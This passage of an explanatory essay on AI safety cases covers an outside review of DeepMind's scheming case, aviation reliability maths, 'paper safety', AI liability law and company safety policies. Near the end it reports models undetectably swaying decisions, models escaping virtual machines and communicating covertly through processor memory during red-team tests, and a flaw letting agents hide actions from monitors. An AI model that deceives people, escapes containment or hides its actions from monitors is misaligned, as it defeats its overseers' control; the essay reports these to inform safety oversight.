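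The evidence for the second premise came from tests. The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's case meaningful support, while two others counted slightly against it. In one of those two, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. DeepMind also hadn't shown that the model was performing as well as it could. The reviewers considered the tests moderate evidence that the model would do badly on similar tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

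They also couldn't tell exactly what DeepMind was claiming. It hadn't defined severe harm or specified whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with its tools and memory. "Internal deployment" could mean use by DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 people. DeepMind expected the result to hold for four months for the model's immediate successors, but during that time its engineers would be trying to improve planning and other abilities that also make a model better at scheming.

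The reviewers want developers to state which decision a safety case supports, describe the system and its surroundings, list the possible hazards, and set a target for the risk of each. They also want developers to specify which changes would make the case invalid, estimate the remaining risk, and, where possible, let trusted outsiders run their own tests and read the logs. They recommend that outsiders try to show that the system is *unsafe*, because the people who wrote the case will naturally look for reasons to believe it.

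They may have held DeepMind to too high a standard. They applied the standard for deploying a system, but they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or published it as research. They praise DeepMind for being open about the weak points and blame most of the gaps on the state of the field. Still, a company that wanted to show control to a regulator would have to do considerably better.

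### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers who build the most critical parts of airliners aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. In 1993 the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained why testing alone cannot show that software fails so rarely.

Suppose that a system has run for $T$ hours without failing, and that beforehand every constant failure rate $\lambda$ seemed equally plausible. The chance that it will survive another $t$ hours is

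$$\int_0^\infty T e^{-\lambda T}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{T}{T+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. To show that its chance of failing in the next hour is only one in a billion, the engineers would have to test it for about a billion hours, or 114,000 years.

An AI developer can test many copies of a model at once, which aircraft makers can't do with aeroplanes. A million copies would complete a billion hours of testing in six weeks. The more serious problem for AI is therefore whether the tests resemble real use, which running more copies through the same tests doesn't solve. The same problem limits the rule of three.

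The DeepMind reviewers point out that a failure rate of one in a billion is a typical target for systems that could do severe harm, and that no known method reaches it by testing a system only from the outside. Many uses of AI don't need a rate that low. RobotCorp's target, for example, is 1 in 10,000 over three months.

Aircraft makers rely on other kinds of evidence. They know how metal fatigues and wires break, they build in backups, and they investigate accidents and change the design. Backups help less than multiplying the failure rates suggests, though. If two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. If just 1% of failures affect both computers at once, both will fail together about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often.

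In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 teams or individuals write a program to the same specification, then ran the programs on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated, probably because people find the same things difficult. An AI model that checks the work of another copy of itself is probably even less independent.

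### Safety cases that only look good

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the practice behind it. In other industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and update it until the system is retired, whereas AI developers mostly write theirs when a finished model is ready for release. Feakins and colleagues object that an aeroplane is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in testing.

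They argue that this undermines the reason for using safety cases in AI at all. Researchers usually justify safety cases by their record in nuclear power and aviation, but that record isn't evidence for a method that leaves out what those industries do. This criticism is fair, but a late safety case can still be useful, since the outside review of DeepMind's safety case found weaknesses that people can now fix.

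AI developers also can't follow the older practice exactly, because they often discover a model's abilities after training, whereas an aircraft engineer can specify a part before anyone makes it. But developers make some important decisions early. Feakins and colleagues suggest that they consider changing the training data or methods to limit a model's knowledge of dangerous weapons. They also suggest weighing the danger of a design that hides a model's reasoning before building the model. Under this approach, OpenAI would have had to weigh that danger before it trained Astra, rather than measure the loss of monitorability afterwards.

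Engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases written only to get a system approved. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

### Does anyone understand the safety case?

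AI could make paper safety worse, because a chatbot can write a long and plausible safety case that nobody at the company understands. Barrett and colleagues therefore want the decision-maker to demonstrate that she understands the argument for safety, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why it is the right decision to be considering.

For each of these, she should be able to trace the reasoning, explain it in her own words, predict what would happen if something changed, raise good objections, and say how the case could change to meet them. The suggested exercises include defending the case without AI and finding the flaw in a convincing but mistaken AI-written argument. Barrett and colleagues devised exercises like these for RobotCorp but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

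She can rely on an expert for what she doesn't understand, if she can give good reasons for trusting that expert. She also keeps a list of the things she doesn't understand and notes whether her decision depends on each one. For example, she doesn't need to know how a piece of test equipment works if she only needs its results and has reason to trust them. If the decision does depend on something she doesn't understand, she has to learn it, find someone she can justifiably rely on, or not go ahead.

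Barrett and colleagues remark that it may be useful to understand that we cannot understand a highly advanced AI. She would list "how the model reaches its decisions" among the things nobody understands, and would then have to ask whether her own decision depends on it. At RobotCorp, her decision depends on it less if the robots' physical limits are reliable. With a superintelligence, her decision would probably depend on it a great deal, and she would have no expert to rely on because nobody has experience with such a system.

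This is a more practical use of Yampolskiy's first step than his own. People who want to build a system that nobody can explain have to show why their decision doesn't depend on having an explanation, though the lack of one doesn't settle whether to build the system.

Barrett and colleagues also point out that the available evidence depends on the kind of system. Engineers can at least partly measure a system that exists. For a planned system that resembles earlier ones, they can draw on experience with those, which is how regulators license new designs. For something unprecedented, such as a superintelligence, people have only analogies and theories, and experts can check the reasoning but not whether the conclusion is right. Barrett and colleagues recommend making decisions about such systems in stages that increase understanding.

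### What the law requires

None of the main laws on frontier AI in Europe, California or New York makes a developer convince a public authority that it can control a model before training or releasing it.

| Rule | What it requires | Must the company show control? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks, and justify accepting the rest | Partly, by criteria that it chooses |
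| California's law on frontier AI | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report serious incidents | No |
| New York's law, from January 2027 | Much the same | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensate people harmed by a defective product | No, but it may have to disprove a defect after an accident |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a safety case. Its rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They normally cover any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, the same figure as in the American bill. Developers must evaluate these models and reduce any serious risks to the public at large. A voluntary code of practice gives the details, and following it is the easiest way for a company to show that it complies.

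Loss of control is one of four risks that companies following the code must always assess. They must decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable and go ahead only if the model meets that standard. By the time they release it, they must give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes what would make the justification fail. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed to checking at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

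But the company chooses the standard, and it doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to agree that the model meets that standard. This is a weaker demand than the one RobotCorp faces in the example, where the limit of 1 in 10,000 is set before RobotCorp makes its argument. A company that sets itself a vague standard will find it easier to justify its decision.

California's SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. They must also publish a summary of their assessment when they release a new frontier model, and report serious incidents to the state. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework or misleads the public about the risks. The law doesn't specify how safe a model has to be, so a developer that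 accurately reports a high risk can still comply.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this rule and brought the law close to California's.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the European and Californian requirements. The processes it describes apply to models the company has released and, "in some cases", to internal use where a model might get around oversight. So a company that complies with these laws may still do much of its training and testing under its own rules, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test.

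### After an accident

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. Victims normally have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused their injury.

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) uses imagined accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools to explain why it is so difficult for victims to prove their case when AI is involved. Even with the maker's documents, training data and logs, an expert may be unable to establish why a network did what it did. The paper concludes that the law should make it easier for victims to prove their case.

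The directive lets a court presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. The victim still has to show that the defect or the link is likely, and the maker can then try to rebut the presumption.

This shifts part of the burden of proof in a way that suits AI models. Under the old rules, a worker hit by a robot was likely to lose the case if nobody could explain why it happened. Now the company may lose instead, which gives it a reason to build robots whose behaviour it can explain.

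But the directive also generally protects a maker from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though EU countries may remove this defence. A developer could argue that no existing test or interpretability tool would have revealed the defect in its model. Courts will have to decide when to accept this argument. If they accept it readily, companies will have less reason to look for new ways in which their models might fail.

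### What the companies promise

Companies have promised more than the law requires, but they can change their promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies with policies meant to keep the risks of their most advanced models acceptable.

Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023 and promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change has some logic, since a pause by one company may only let a less careful one get ahead. But Anthropic may now continue without adequate safeguards because of what its competitors are doing, which doesn't make its own model any safer.

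The new policy relies more on published risk reports. Outsiders have checked some of Anthropic's reports, including two that METR reviewed on the danger that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. The public gets better information than before, but less assurance that Anthropic will stop if the reports reveal serious risks.

OpenAI has moved in the other direction, at least on paper. In its *Preparedness Framework*, the company promised not to release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, the promise also covers development. OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework,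 Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

That month OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results) on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). So lack of evidence was enough to delay the training, even though nobody had shown the new model would cause harm. OpenAI applies the same principle on a smaller scale when its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

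In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Two months later, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases (OpenAI, 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*). It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. It also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which partly answers the criticism that AI developers wait too long to make a safety case.

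OpenAI's argument for safety during training is mainly about control. The company acknowledges that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains frontier models without access to the live internet and monitors what they do. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, these models found ways out of the virtual machines meant to contain the agents and a hidden way for agents to communicate through a processor's memory. OpenAI says it has dealt with both.

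The company will keep the internet restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that it hasn't described those safeguards. A safety case should state in advance which safeguards would be sufficient. Otherwise the people who want to lift the restriction can decide afterwards that the evidence they have is enough.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also checked some of OpenAI's safeguards in a pilot outside review. They found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards in use. The reviewers had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.
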